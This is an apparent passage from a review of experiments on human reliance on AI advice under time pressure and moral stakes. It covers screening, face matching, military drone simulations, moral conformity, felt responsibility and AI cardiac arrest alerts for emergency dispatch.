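Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, asked 45 novices to find guns and knives in X-ray images of luggage. After a glimpse of the whole image, participants could see only what lay inside a small window that they moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each bag they inspected. People with 5 seconds per bag detected weapons less well than people with 10 seconds, and inspected less of the bags that contained no weapon. This finding covers trials with and without automated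 advice, so it shows that time pressure reduces searching, but not that people relied on the advice instead of searching. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, cite a medical experiment that comes closer to showing this, in which people who had an automated aid searched X-rays less when they were short of time.

Advice can also act as an anchor, meaning early information that pulls later judgements towards it. According to *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023), adjusting away from an anchor takes effort, and people under time pressure may stop too early. A dispatcher who sees "consider nurse line" before forming a view starts from that option and could stay too close to it despite worrying symptoms, even after asking every question. This suggests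 that advice would do less damage if it appeared after the dispatcher had reached a first answer.

Following advice without checking it can also be sensible, because checking takes time and other callers may be waiting. Suppose that 4% of prompts are wrong, that one more minute of questions would expose half of those, and that following a wrong prompt does 100 units of harm on average. The extra minute then prevents an average of 0.04 × 0.5 × 100 = 2 units of harm. On a quiet morning, the delay does almost no harm, so the dispatcher should ask the questions. If other callers are waiting and the delay does them 3 units of harm, the dispatcher should accept the prompt without further questions.

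A dispatcher who accepts AI prompts without checking them throughout a busy evening will follow every wrong one. This is overreliance, but the decision not to check is still right. It is also an ethical choice, because it puts the current caller at slightly greater risk for the sake of those in the queue. It works only if the dispatcher has a fair idea of how often the prompts are wrong.

Dispatchers may accept AI prompts without checking them because they have good reason to save time or because of automation bias, and the call log can look exactly the same in both cases. Those saving time will start checking again when the queue clears, when a supervisor warns that the prompts have become less reliable, or when the caller says something that doesn't fit, but those with automation bias will carry on accepting the prompts. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use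 for psychologists*, a review, divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system did not prompt them. Most of the experiments on time pressure concern wrong advice that people can accept or reject, so they provide less evidence about dispatchers who overlook a dangerous call because no warning appeared.

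*Automated decision aids* modelled decisions as a process in which a person gathers evidence until there is enough to answer. The results suggest that people mostly treated an unreliable aid as an adviser whose opinion they could weigh, but added a reliable aid's advice directly to the evidence, more or less as if they had seen it themselves. People who trusted the aid more tended to do this more. It makes sense to give a reliable aid more weight, but its rare errors then enter the evidence in the same way as its correct answers.

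### Two measures of reliance

How often people change their answers to match an AI's is a poor measure of overreliance. Hua and colleagues showed 129 people pairs of photographs for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and asked whether both showed the same person. Participants gave a first answer, saw the verdict of a simulated facial recognition system and then gave a final answer. They changed their answer in 17.7% of trials with the 2-second limit and 14.8% with the 10-second limit. Their first answers were also less accurate with the 2-second limit, so they disagreed more often with a system that was nearly always right. The higher rate of switching is therefore not enough to show overreliance, because participants had both more opportunities and more reason to switch.

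Researchers avoid this problem by looking only at cases where the advice contradicts the person's first answer. *Relative AI reliance* is the rate at which people switch to correct advice after giving a wrong first answer. *Relative self-reliance* is the rate at which they keep a correct first answer after receiving wrong advice.

Suppose a triage nurse assesses a few hundred patients before seeing the AI's assessments. In 40 cases the nurse is wrong and the AI is right, and the nurse switches to the AI's answer in 30 of them, so relative AI reliance is 30/40 = 0.75. In another 20 cases the nurse is right and the AI is wrong, and the nurse keeps the original answer in 8 of them, so relative self-reliance is 8/20 = 0.40. The AI's advice leads the nurse to correct 30 mistakes and make 12 new ones, a net gain of 18 correct assessments, even though the nurse gave up a right answer in 60% of the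 cases where the AI wrongly disagreed.

The sum of the two measures shows how well the nurse can tell good advice from bad. If there are only two possible answers, a nurse who couldn't tell when the AI was wrong would switch equally often whether it was right or wrong, and the measures would add up to 1. This nurse's total is 1.15, which is only a little better. If time pressure only makes people more willing to switch, relative AI reliance will rise, self-reliance will fall by about as much, and the total will stay about the same. If it makes people worse at telling good advice from bad, the total will fall. The distinction matters because more willingness to switch can improve results when the advice is usually right, but being worse at spotting bad advice never helps.

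Both measures leave out cases where the person and the AI make the same mistake. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2025), a pathology experiment, examines this problem as false confirmation, in which a wrong AI supports a person's wrong opinion. Hua and colleagues found that people often became more confident after the system agreed with them. False confirmation could stop a hurried overseer from looking again, but it would not affect their score on either measure.

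A more serious limitation for the ethics of emergencies is that both measures need an answer key. A bag contains a knife or it doesn't, but no key tells us whether a service should divert a caller with a 3% risk of serious illness. These experiments therefore test whether people catch factual errors, not ethical ones. (An exception is Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, who had military cadets and officers make moral choices about simulated drone strikes.)

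### Experiments with a time limit

Researchers in this debate often cite a later luggage-screening study by Rieger and Manzey. As Salatino and colleagues describe it, participants had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each X-ray, with or without an automated aid. Those with less time did worse whether or not they had the aid, and participants agreed with many of the aid's wrong recommendations. Neither result is evidence that time pressure increases overreliance, because performance also fell without the aid and participants could have agreed with many wrong recommendations under either time limit. In a second version, participants received the advice after inspecting the X-ray themselves, and time pressure then harmed the performance only of those working without the aid.

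Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?*, provide better evidence that time pressure makes people miss an aid's mistakes. Their participants had either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject automated advice about the best uninhabited vehicle to send on each mission. With 12 seconds, they used the advice less accurately and found the work more demanding. Salatino and colleagues report that the participants also detected fewer of the aid's errors. A more transparent display improved people's use of the advice overall but did not remove the effect of time pressure, perhaps because people in a hurry cannot take in the extra information.

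The effect of time pressure also depends on when it occurs. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) used spatial puzzles and estimates of quantity to separate the time people had before giving a first answer from the time they had afterwards to weigh the AI's suggestion. The effect of cutting the time before the first answer varied by task. People followed the AI more when they had longer to consider its suggestion, but they tended to stick to their first answers. The results do not show whether the extra time helped people tell right suggestions from wrong ones. They do suggest that a dispatcher who has already decided to send an ambulance, and then has three seconds to respond to an AI prompt, may ignore it.

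One possible explanation is that people in a hurry keep whichever answer is already there because that is quickest. They would accept the AI's advice if it came first, but keep their own answer if they had already given one.

Swaroop and colleagues tested both arrangements. Participants prescribed medicines to imaginary sick aliens by applying a set of rules, with all the necessary information on the screen. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a correct but second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes. Some had no timer, while others had one for the whole session and another for the recommended 60 seconds per alien. The researchers defined overreliance as the share of wrong or second-best recommendations that people copied. When measuring accuracy, they gave the second-best medicine half a point.

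| | Accuracy, without and with timers | Seconds per alien, without and with timers | Overreliance, without and with timers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66, 0.51 | 86, 44 | none possible |
| Advice shown first | 0.77, 0.74 | 76, 41 | 0.41, 0.59 |
| Own answer first, then advice | 0.79, 0.76 | 79, 55 | 0.36, 0.44 |

When the advice came first, time pressure raised overreliance from 41% to 59%, a statistically significant increase and one of the clearest signs that hurry makes people follow bad advice. Accuracy fell only from 0.77 to 0.74 because the advice was usually good, and people saved a lot of time by following it. Someone who measured only accuracy and speed would have judged the timers a success and missed the rise in overreliance. When people had to answer before seeing the advice, overreliance rose less, but they took 14 seconds longer per alien than those who saw the advice first.

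The overreliance figure probably overstates how much the AI's advice led people to choose a worse medicine. It includes people who would have chosen the same second-best medicine without advice, which is easy to do when time is short and people can settle for the first medicine that fits the rules. The relative self-reliance measure would exclude them.

An earlier experiment by the same team, with 159 people, did not find a significant increase in overreliance under time pressure. Each person alternated between five-minute shifts with and without timers. Overreliance on advice shown first was 56% with timers and 51% without. The researchers noticed that people who had worked under timers behaved much the same after the timers were gone. If dispatchers do the same, they could carry habits from the busiest hour of a shift into quieter hours, when they have time to check the advice. This would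 suggest automation bias more than a sensible response to a queue. But participants still had an incentive to treat as many aliens as they could, so hurrying may still have been reasonable.

Participants also differed a good deal in how often they copied bad advice, and those who copied it often in the first half of the session tended to do so in the second half. The less reliant half of participants were more accurate than both the AI alone and people who had no AI, even under the timers. So some people can oversee an AI well in a hurry, at least when everything they need is on the screen.

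Time pressure can even improve how people use an aid. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes earlier research by Rice and Keller in which people with plenty of time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Under time pressure, people tended to follow the aid and did at least as well as it would have. Hua and colleagues point out that this kind of benefit depends on the system being accurate.

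Their experiment leaves open whether time pressure changes how people respond to wrong advice. The facial recognition system was right in 92.3% of trials, and participants knew this. It raised their accuracy from 65% to 79%, well below what they would have achieved by always agreeing with it. When the system was wrong, seeing its answer reduced participants' accuracy by 44% with a 2-second limit and by 31% with a 10-second limit. This difference was not statistically significant, but the system made only two errors under each time limit, so the experiment had little chance of detecting a real difference. A service that wants to audit its staff faces the same problem if its system rarely makes errors, since it may take months to collect enough wrong recommendations to tell whether anyone catches them.

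Hua and colleagues also recorded how sure people were before they saw the system's verdict. Those who had guessed changed their answer to match the system in 30% of trials when it was right and 33% when it was wrong. Those who had felt definitely sure did so in 6.7% of trials either way. These percentages include trials where the person and the system already agreed. People seem to have changed their answers because they were unsure rather than because the advice was good. If so, time pressure could increase overreliance by making people less sure.

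### Professionals and language models

Most participants in these experiments were novices, but bad advice can also mislead experienced professionals. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Dratsch and colleagues did not compare time limits, so their results don't show whether expertise protects people who are in a hurry.

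Language models give explanations that sound convincing whether or not they are true. For *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) recruited 302 people online to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. People are little better than chance at this task, and the researchers chose a set of reviews on which the AI's advice was wrong half the time. One group also saw explanations written by ChatGPT, which was told to justify whichever verdict the AI gave, so the same review could come with an argument for either answer.

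Without time pressure, these explanations improved both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. When people had to answer within 30 seconds to earn a bonus, both measures fell significantly in this group, which suggests that people became worse at telling good advice from bad. Haduong and Smith conclude instead that stress made people rely more on the AI, and one participant admitted to just going along with it in the timed cases. But if people had simply relied on it more, relative AI reliance should have risen. Each person judged only eight reviews under the time limit, four of them with wrong advice, so the individual scores are rough.

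The time limit didn't require anyone to rush, but people took about 20 seconds per review on average with it, compared with about 30 without it. The feeling of being timed seems to have made them give up time they could have used. A countdown next to a recommendation could also make emergency staff rush, even if it gives them plenty of time.

It is still unclear whether language models cause more automation bias than older systems. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised study in which physicians followed a language model's wrong advice in their diagnostic reasoning, which shows that the bias can occur with these models. According to *Augmentation or erosion*, it is plausible that fluent and confident language makes the bias worse, but none of the studies it identified had tested this directly.

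### When more is at stake

Johnson (2026), in *Raising the Stakes*, tested whether people guard against bad AI advice more when a mistake would be serious. Participants diagnosed a fictional bone disease from 40 images of invented creatures, first alone and then with AI advice, which was wrong for 12 of the images. The images were the same both times but appeared in a different order. The low-stakes group read that the disease was mild and was offered a £1.50 bonus for at least 75% accuracy. The high-stakes group read that the disease was life-threatening and its treatment invasive, and their £4.50 bonus would shrink if their accuracy fell below 90%.

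Johnson expected the high-stakes group to be more accurate and less prone to overreliance. With the AI's advice, that group took longer over their diagnoses than the low-stakes group but were no more accurate. When the AI was wrong, they were wrong more often than the low-stakes group, a statistically significant difference of small to medium size. Median relative self-reliance was 0.33 in the high-stakes group and 0.42 in the low-stakes group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.054). Median relative AI reliance was 0.67 and 0.61, respectively. Adding medians is a crude check, but the totals are 1.00 and 1.03, so neither group seems to have been good at recognizing when the AI was wrong.

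The result is best treated as a trend that needs a larger study. Only 52 people remained in the analysis, and both groups rated the task as equally important, so the higher stakes may not have felt very high. The first answers also came from the earlier round, so someone who was unsure about an image and happened to answer differently the second time would count as having deferred to the AI.

Johnson's results on deliberation are the most relevant to emergencies. In the low-stakes group, people who took longer were more likely to hold firm against wrong advice. An increase of one standard deviation in decision time multiplied the odds of holding firm by about 3.09. In the high-stakes group, that multiplier was 0.32 times as large, or about 1, so taking longer made no difference. Johnson concludes that high-stakes participants deferred more to wrong advice the longer they took, but these estimates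 suggest only that the benefit of extra time disappeared. Johnson also did not assign decision times, so participants may have taken longer on the images they found hardest.

Haduong and Smith found something similar when they threatened to deduct money for wrong answers. People took 40% longer to give their first answers and 10% longer to consider the advice, but their overall performance hardly changed.

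*The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* reports the opposite result. Participants assigned vehicles to missions with the help of an unreliable aid, and the researchers used money to make some decisions riskier than others. When the risk was high, people checked the advice more often and rejected more of the wrong advice. These participants could pay to verify the advice with a calculator, whereas Johnson's could only look at the same picture for longer. Johnson suggests that people in that study found it hard to confirm their own judgements and may have deferred to the AI for that reason, or to share the responsibility.

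If this explains the difference, extra time protects overseers only when they have a way to use it. A dispatcher with another minute can ask the dizzy man about chest pain, his medicines and whether anyone is with him. His answers may show that the prompt is wrong about his health, but they won't reveal the threshold that triggers the prompt.

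## Moral choices and responsibility with an AI adviser

Most experiments on AI moral advice have been brief laboratory studies, often asking participants whether to sacrifice one person to save others. In some that are closer to emergency work, military cadets made decisions about simulated attacks. Like an emergency call, a simulated drone strike involves little time and incomplete information, and people may die whichever option the operator picks. But the drone operator kills deliberately, whereas a dispatcher leaves someone to wait.

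### Drone strikes in four seconds

At the Royal Military Academy in Brussels, Salatino and colleagues had 36 cadets and officers play drone operators. In each trial, participants read about a possible target and the risks to civilians, allied troops and infrastructure, then decided whether to attack. Some scenarios clearly justified an attack and others clearly ruled one out. In the rest, which the researchers called moral trials, an attack would eliminate enemies but was likely to harm civilians or infrastructure, while holding fire could endanger allied troops. Participants had 15 seconds to decide in half the blocks and 4 seconds in the rest. They sometimes worked alone and sometimes received an AI recommendation after reviewing the scenario.

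The researchers expected participants to rely more on the AI when they had less time, but the only effect on attack rates they report is that of scenario type. Participants attacked in 95.8% of the trials that clearly justified it, 1.8% of those that ruled it out and 60.3% of the moral trials. The researchers still link time pressure to overreliance in their discussion, which goes beyond their data. The attack rate is also a poor measure of overreliance. If an AI recommends attacking in some moral trials and holding fire in others, people who always obey it could attack as often overall as people who ignore it. The published statistics also imply that the analysis of attack rates included only 28 people.

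Participants did feel slightly less responsible when they had the AI's advice or less time to decide. After each decision, they saw a picture of the outcome and rated their responsibility from −100 to 100. The average rating was 75.22 without the AI and 69.11 with it. It was 73.26 with a 15-second limit and 70.82 with a 4-second limit; in moral trials, the shorter limit lowered it from 73.82 to 70.28. These differences are statistically significant but small. The AI lowered the average by about 3% of the scale's range and the shorter limit by about 1%, and participants still felt largely responsible in every condition.

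A follow-up preprint, *Split-Second Decisions*, tested overreliance more directly by including some AI suggestions that were obviously wrong. The cadets and officers were more likely to make wrong and morally questionable choices when the AI recommended them. Time pressure did not increase this effect and did not significantly change moral decisions by itself.

No other experiment has come as close to testing whether a deadline makes people defer to an AI on a moral question, and this one found no sign that it does. But obviously wrong advice is the easiest kind to reject, and a deadline might do more harm when an error takes thought to find. Participants may also have been less likely to defer if they could think about the case before seeing the AI's advice. When Swaroop and colleagues had people prescribe medicines, time pressure raised overreliance less if people gave their own answer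 before seeing the AI's. Participants in the first Brussels experiment at least had a chance to form a view before the recommendation appeared. If the follow-up kept that order, its result may not apply to a dispatcher who sees a prompt while still asking questions.

The two Brussels studies may also share participants. Both recruited cadets and officers, and both used 15 scenarios of each type, so it is safer not to count them as independent evidence.

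### Advice that changes moral choices

An AI can change a moral choice without making a factual mistake. *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025) reports another experiment by the Brussels team, in which cadets did the drone task without an AI, with an aggressive AI and with a conservative one. The AI influenced their decisions in the morally difficult scenarios. The two AIs differed in how readily they would risk civilian lives, so a cadet could not have worked out which one to follow by checking the facts. An ambulance service makes a similar choice when it sets its threshold at 1% or 5%.

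*Robots in the moral loop* (2025) tested whether people who had worked with an adviser for a long time would take its moral advice. For three months, 62 American military cadets did command-and-control exercises with an assistant, which was a humanoid robot for 41 of them and a person for the other 21. Each cadet then faced a wartime dilemma with five options, which ranged between sacrificing all the soldiers to save the civilians and doing the reverse. The approximate number of deaths appeared beside each option. The cadets first chose without advice. They chose again after their assistant recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians, and a third time after the assistant recommended minimising civilian deaths, even though more soldiers would die.

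Thirty of the 62 cadets changed their choice after the first recommendation. The robot was about as influential as the human, with 20 of 41 cadets changing their choice in one group and 10 of 21 in the other. Twenty-eight of those 30 changed again after the second recommendation, and 16 of the 30 ended with their original choice.

Neither recommendation contained new facts, because the cadets could see the death tolls from the start. Each stressed a different consideration, and the cadets' written explanations changed accordingly. The share who mentioned keeping total deaths low fell from 49% after the first recommendation to 22% after the second, while the share who mentioned protecting civilians rose from 33% to 57%. Hardly any cadets said they were just following the assistant's advice. Several said they didn't trust a machine on moral questions, and one wrote of the robot, "He is a computer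 program and does not know moral correctness." The robot still influenced choices about as much as the human did, so an overseer's stated distrust of an AI is not good evidence that its advice has no effect.

The study had no control group that answered three times without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answers just because the researchers asked again. Every cadet also received the recommendations in the same order, and the second may have worked so well because it matched what most of them already believed. The researchers report no time limit. Hearing the case for the other side led most of these cadets to reconsider, but an overseer in an emergency usually gets one recommendation and never hears that case.

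Recommendations often come with reasons, and in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) tested how much the reasons add to a recommendation's influence. They adapted psychologist Solomon Asch's 1950s experiments, in which people gave plainly wrong answers to match a unanimous group. Their 165 participants, in Russia, answered 18 moral dilemmas. Some answered without influence, while others joined a video call with six people who were secretly working for the experimenters and all gave the same answer. Two more groups heard a robotic voice they believed was an autonomous AI's. For one group, the voice gave only an answer; for the other, it added a sentence or two citing an ethical principle. In 12 of the dilemmas, the answers participants heard went against common moral norms.

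The researchers concluded that the AI that gave reasons influenced people about as much as the human majority did, and significantly more than the AI that gave none. On their index, where lower scores are supposed to mean more conformity, the averages were 1.12 for the human majority, 1.23 for the AI with reasons and 1.56 for the AI without. The difference between the first two was not significant, but its standard error was 0.15, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.4. That range includes zero, but also differences larger than the 0.33 between the two AIs.

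The index itself is a bigger problem. According to the paper, it measures how far people's answers were from "predicted" answers taken from the control group. But the control group answered without any influence, so a low score should mean people resisted the advice. Elsewhere the researchers define conformity as agreeing with the answers that went against moral norms, which would fit their conclusion. The description of the index may be wrong, but the result is hard to rely on until someone clears this up.

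Participants gave each answer aloud and wrote one down privately. With the human majority, 56% of spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6% for the AI with reasons and 0.8% for the AI without. Venerina and colleagues infer that the AI's reasons changed people's minds. However, spoken and written answers would also match if people openly disagreed with the AI, and the gap was smallest for the AI without reasons, which the researchers thought had influenced people least. If the inference is right, reasons could make oversight harder. A dispatcher who goes along with colleagues but privately disagrees may raise the problem later, whereas one who has accepted a short ethical argument from an AI may no longer see a problem.

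### When people ignore the AI

In other experiments, an AI made no detectable difference. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each played a gunner protecting colleagues from a distance and watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger appeared with a weapon, a camera or a phone. They were to shoot only if they positively identified hostile intent. Some clips had labels imitating vision AI, software that detects and names objects in a picture. Some of the labels were wrong.

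The first 54 trainees, who saw clear footage, made the correct decision 78.6% of the time with correct AI labels, 78.2% with no labels and 75.9% with incorrect labels. The researchers suspected that these trainees could see well enough not to need the labels, so they blurred the footage for the other 27. The labels still had no statistically significant effect. Many trainees said they had stopped trusting the AI after its first mistake.

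These results do not rule out an influence from vision AI. The second group was so small that a large effect could have gone undetected. In the researchers' model, the chance of a correct decision on one type of blurred clip was 87% with incorrect labels and 70% with none, and even this difference was not significant. The study was also not a good test of time pressure, since some trainees found the clips too slow to feel any urgency. Finally, a label such as "rifle" only describes what is on the screen, and a recommendation to shoot might have had more effect.

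In the clear clips, nearly a third of the trainees' shots were probably at people who posed no threat. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues conclude instead that the trainees hesitated to shoot, because they report that trainees were right 96.1% of the time when they should have held fire and 68.9% of the time when they should have shot. But about half of the clips called for each decision, so these figures would give an overall accuracy of about 82.5%, and the actual figure was 77.6%. The numbers fit much better if 96.1% is the share of decisions to hold fire that were correct and 68.9% is the share of decisions to shoot that were correct.

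The researchers' model supports this reading. For one version of the clear clips, the estimated chance of a correct decision was 94% when the stranger held a rifle but only 32% when he held a camera, which had an unusual shape. At that rate, about two-thirds of the trainees would have shot a man holding a camera. A correct label might have prevented this mistake, yet overall accuracy was hardly any better with correct labels than with none.

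Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues point out in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, an article about the same experiments, that optimists and pessimists about military AI both assume that soldiers will pay attention to it. Other experiments suggest that people often do. Colin Holbrook and colleagues gave 558 participants control of a simulated armed drone and let a robot comment on their decisions. The robot's advice was random, but it swayed participants even though they knew it could be wrong, according to UC Merced's *Study: People Facing Life-or-Death Choice Put Too Much Trust in AI*. The Houston Herald reports that the researchers first showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and the aftermath of a drone strike. Reminding people of the moral stakes was therefore not enough to make them disregard random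 advice.

The Australian trainees were confident in what they saw, even when they were wrong, while Holbrook's team designed their task to make people uncertain. This may explain the different results, because Hua and colleagues also found that people mostly deferred to a face-matching system when unsure of their own answer. If so, an AI could influence overseers more when they don't know what is right.

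### What the experimenters pointed out

None of these studies measured moral awareness. In all the tasks, the experimenters pointed out much of what participants would otherwise have had to notice themselves. The Brussels participants read about the risks to civilians in every scenario. According to the supplement to *Split-Second Decisions*, the researchers built 128 situations from details such as the probability and number of civilian casualties, and five officers judged which were morally demanding. The American cadets saw how many people would die under each option, the Russian participants answered versions of the trolley problem, and the Australian trainees had their rules for opening fire in front of them.

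Like Rehren's analysis of moral dilemmas without AI, the Brussels finding on time pressure cannot show whether hurrying stops people from noticing that lives are at stake.

The American cadets' explanations are the closest thing to a record of what people noticed, because the cadets could mention any consideration. But they explained only the choices they made after receiving advice. There is no record of what they were thinking about before the assistant mentioned total deaths or civilians, so nobody can tell whether its advice made them stop thinking about other considerations.

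A small change to the Brussels task would test awareness. The screen would show the enemy's position and the AI's recommendation, but participants would have to press a button to see the risk to civilians. The share who pressed it before accepting a recommendation would measure how often people looked for the moral issue, separately from what they did once they found it. The clock would have to stop while they read, because a four-second limit could keep people from looking even if they wanted to.

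### Felt responsibility and the power to choose

An AI can narrow an overseer's options as well as recommend one. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) examines how this affects how responsible people feel. In the experiment, 274 people monitored a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations, such as bad weather. Each time, they had seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. For some groups, a simulated AI greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving only four, two or one. Participants could not select the greyed-out actions (*Give Me a Choice*, 2024, an earlier report on the experiment). In the first nine situations, the correct action was always available. In the tenth, the drone crashed whatever they did. Participants then rated how responsible they were for the crash.

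People with only one available action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, who did not differ significantly from one another. They also felt that they had done less to cause the crash and understood it less well. However, they had made better decisions in the first nine situations, and no other restriction improved accuracy. The researchers therefore see a trade-off between the drone's safety and its overseers' sense of responsibility.

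Nobody could have prevented the tenth crash, yet the people with several buttons felt responsible for it. Those with one button judged their position more accurately. Felt responsibility seems to have depended on whether people appeared to have a choice, not on whether the choice could make any difference, though the participants had just been through nine situations in which choosing well did matter. The last crash suggests that people can feel as responsible when their choice has no effect as when it does, and Faas and colleagues warn designers against offering "pseudo-choices".

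Having only one available action is also close to being ordered to take it. *Influence of AI behavior* and its companion studies concern advice that people could refuse, but earlier research cited in *Influence of voluntary action and outcome valence on the sense of agency* found that people who follow orders to harm others tend to feel less responsible for the harm. Participants with one action could still reject it, but did so in only 22 of about 700 decisions.

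After each decision, Faas and colleagues also asked participants which information they had considered and why, and used the answers to check that they were paying attention. Researchers could use a question like this to find out whether people notice a moral issue by themselves, because it doesn't mention ethics. They would need a task in which making one person safer put another at greater risk, and this study's task did not involve that trade-off.

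### Does feeling less responsible change what people do?

Dobos and colleagues describe a worry known as moral buffering, in which people hand a machine a hard decision to avoid feeling guilty if it goes wrong, and may then take less care over it. On this account, feeling less responsible is an early sign of worse decisions.

The follow-up experiment in Brussels gives some reason to doubt that feeling less responsible leads directly to careless deference. Participants felt less responsible when they worked with the AI, especially under high time pressure, but time pressure did not make them follow more of its bad advice. They also seemed to adjust their sense of responsibility when the AI made a mistake, so they had not simply handed responsibility over to it.

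The timing of the ratings also makes them hard to interpret. Participants rated their responsibility after seeing the outcome in the first Brussels experiment, and after a crash in the drone-monitoring experiment. A low rating could therefore reflect an attempt to come to terms with a bad result rather than a low sense of responsibility that influenced the decision.

Psychologists also measure people's sense of control indirectly, through their perception of time. *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* explains that people perceive the time between a movement and its result as shorter when the movement is voluntary. In the experiment with aggressive and conservative AIs, an implicit measure of agency was higher in the morally difficult scenarios, while cadets reported less responsibility with either AI than without one. These findings involve different comparisons, so they don't conflict,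 but they suggest that people's sense of control and the responsibility they report can change for different reasons.

There is stronger evidence that people behave less honestly when they delegate a task to an AI. *AI assistants encourage dishonesty* (Rahwan, 2025) summarises 13 experiments with more than 8,000 participants that found this effect. Spreading responsibility can make people feel less guilty about unethical behaviour, according to a Scientific American article on the research. However, delegating a task differs from accepting advice because the overseer of a recommendation still makes the final decision. A dispatcher also has little to gain from making a dishonest decision.

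### The moral crumple zone

An overseer can feel little responsibility for a decision and still be blamed for it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the person closest to an automated system takes the blame when it fails, despite having little control over what happened, and this protects the system and the organisations behind it.

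Participants with one available action would have fit this description if their drone had been real. They had seven seconds and one button, and a log would have shown that a human approved the action. A dispatcher who follows a prompt could be in a similar position if the man with dizziness dies at home. The service could say that the dispatcher was free to ignore the prompt, although the dispatcher had no say in the threshold and may not have known it.

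Following AI advice can also protect a person from blame. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* describes how commanders who trust their own judgement and are wrong may look negligent, while those who followed an AI can argue that they used the most advanced tool available. How the organisation treats mistakes determines whether an overseer is protected or takes the blame for the system's failure.

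None of the experiments described here varied the blame people could expect, but the earlier threshold formula shows how blame could affect a dispatcher's decisions. Suppose a dispatcher cares only about avoiding blame. *C* is then the blame for sending a needless ambulance against the prompt's advice, and *H* is the blame for missing an emergency after following the prompt. If the prompt shields the dispatcher, so that *H* is only 4 times *C*, the dispatcher will send an ambulance only when the risk of serious illness is above 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. If the dispatcher is instead a crumple zone, with *H* at 199 times *C*, the dispatcher will send one whenever the risk is above 0.5%.

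For a caller with a 3% risk, the first dispatcher would follow the prompt and the second would override it. If the service regards a missed emergency as 99 times as bad as a needless ambulance, it would want a threshold of 1%. The first dispatcher would then leave too many sick people without an ambulance, and the second would send too many ambulances and keep other callers waiting. Both may know exactly who bears the risk. The problem is their motivation, so changing how the service assigns blame would help more than reminding them of the ethical issue.

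## AI triage of emergency calls and emergency department patients

In a cardiac arrest the heart stops pumping blood, and the patient usually dies within minutes unless someone starts chest compressions. A dispatcher who recognises the arrest from the caller's description can talk a bystander through the compressions. In 2021 Stig Blomberg and colleagues published a trial of AI alerts for these calls at Copenhagen's emergency dispatch centre. The calls date from September 2018 to December 2019, so the technology is old. But the researchers assigned the alerts at random during real emergencies, so the trial is better evidence about dispatchers than a simulation or a before-and-after comparison.

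### Cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen

Software from the Danish company Corti analysed 169,049 calls as they happened and flagged 5,242 as possible cardiac arrests, of which 654 turned out to be cardiac arrests. Dispatchers saw alerts for only about half of the flagged calls, chosen at random.

Dispatchers who saw alerts recognised 296 of 318 cardiac arrests (93.1%), and those who did not recognised 304 of 336 (90.5%). The difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.15), but the trial was too small to rule out a useful benefit. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a drop of about 2 percentage points to a gain of about 7.

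The software by itself flagged 85.0% of confirmed arrests, while dispatchers without alerts recognised 77.5%. This advantage hardly helped, partly because the software mostly flagged arrests that dispatchers would have recognised anyway. If the alerts had made no difference, dispatchers who saw them would have recognised about 288 of their 318 arrests. The alerts could therefore have helped them recognise only about 30 more, and seem to have helped with eight.

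False alarms are probably another reason. About seven in eight alerts were false, and alerts were far less likely to be right when the dispatcher did not already suspect an arrest. In the group with hidden alerts, the software raised 2,325 false alarms and flagged 32 arrests that the dispatcher missed. An alert therefore had only about a 1.4% chance of being right (32 in 2,357) when the dispatcher did not suspect an arrest. This estimate is slightly low, because dispatchers also suspected an arrest in some of the false alarms.

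Even so, ignoring such an alert might have been a mistake. By the threshold formula, a 1.4% chance of an arrest justifies acting if missing one is more than about 73 times as bad as responding to a false alarm. Asking again whether the patient is breathing normally takes a few seconds, so missing an arrest is surely much more than 73 times as bad as asking unnecessarily. Telling a bystander to press hard on the chest of someone whose heart is beating is riskier, though it seldom causes serious injury.

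The dispatcher made that choice on each call, but the people who configured the software had already set it to accept about seven false alarms for every cardiac arrest it found. A stricter threshold for alerts would have made each one more likely to be correct, but the software would have missed more arrests.

The Copenhagen alerts only ever prompted dispatchers to give more help, so following every alert would have wasted some time but rarely put a caller at risk. In Seattle, however, Corti's software prompts dispatchers to give some callers less help.

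### How Seattle came to use the prompts

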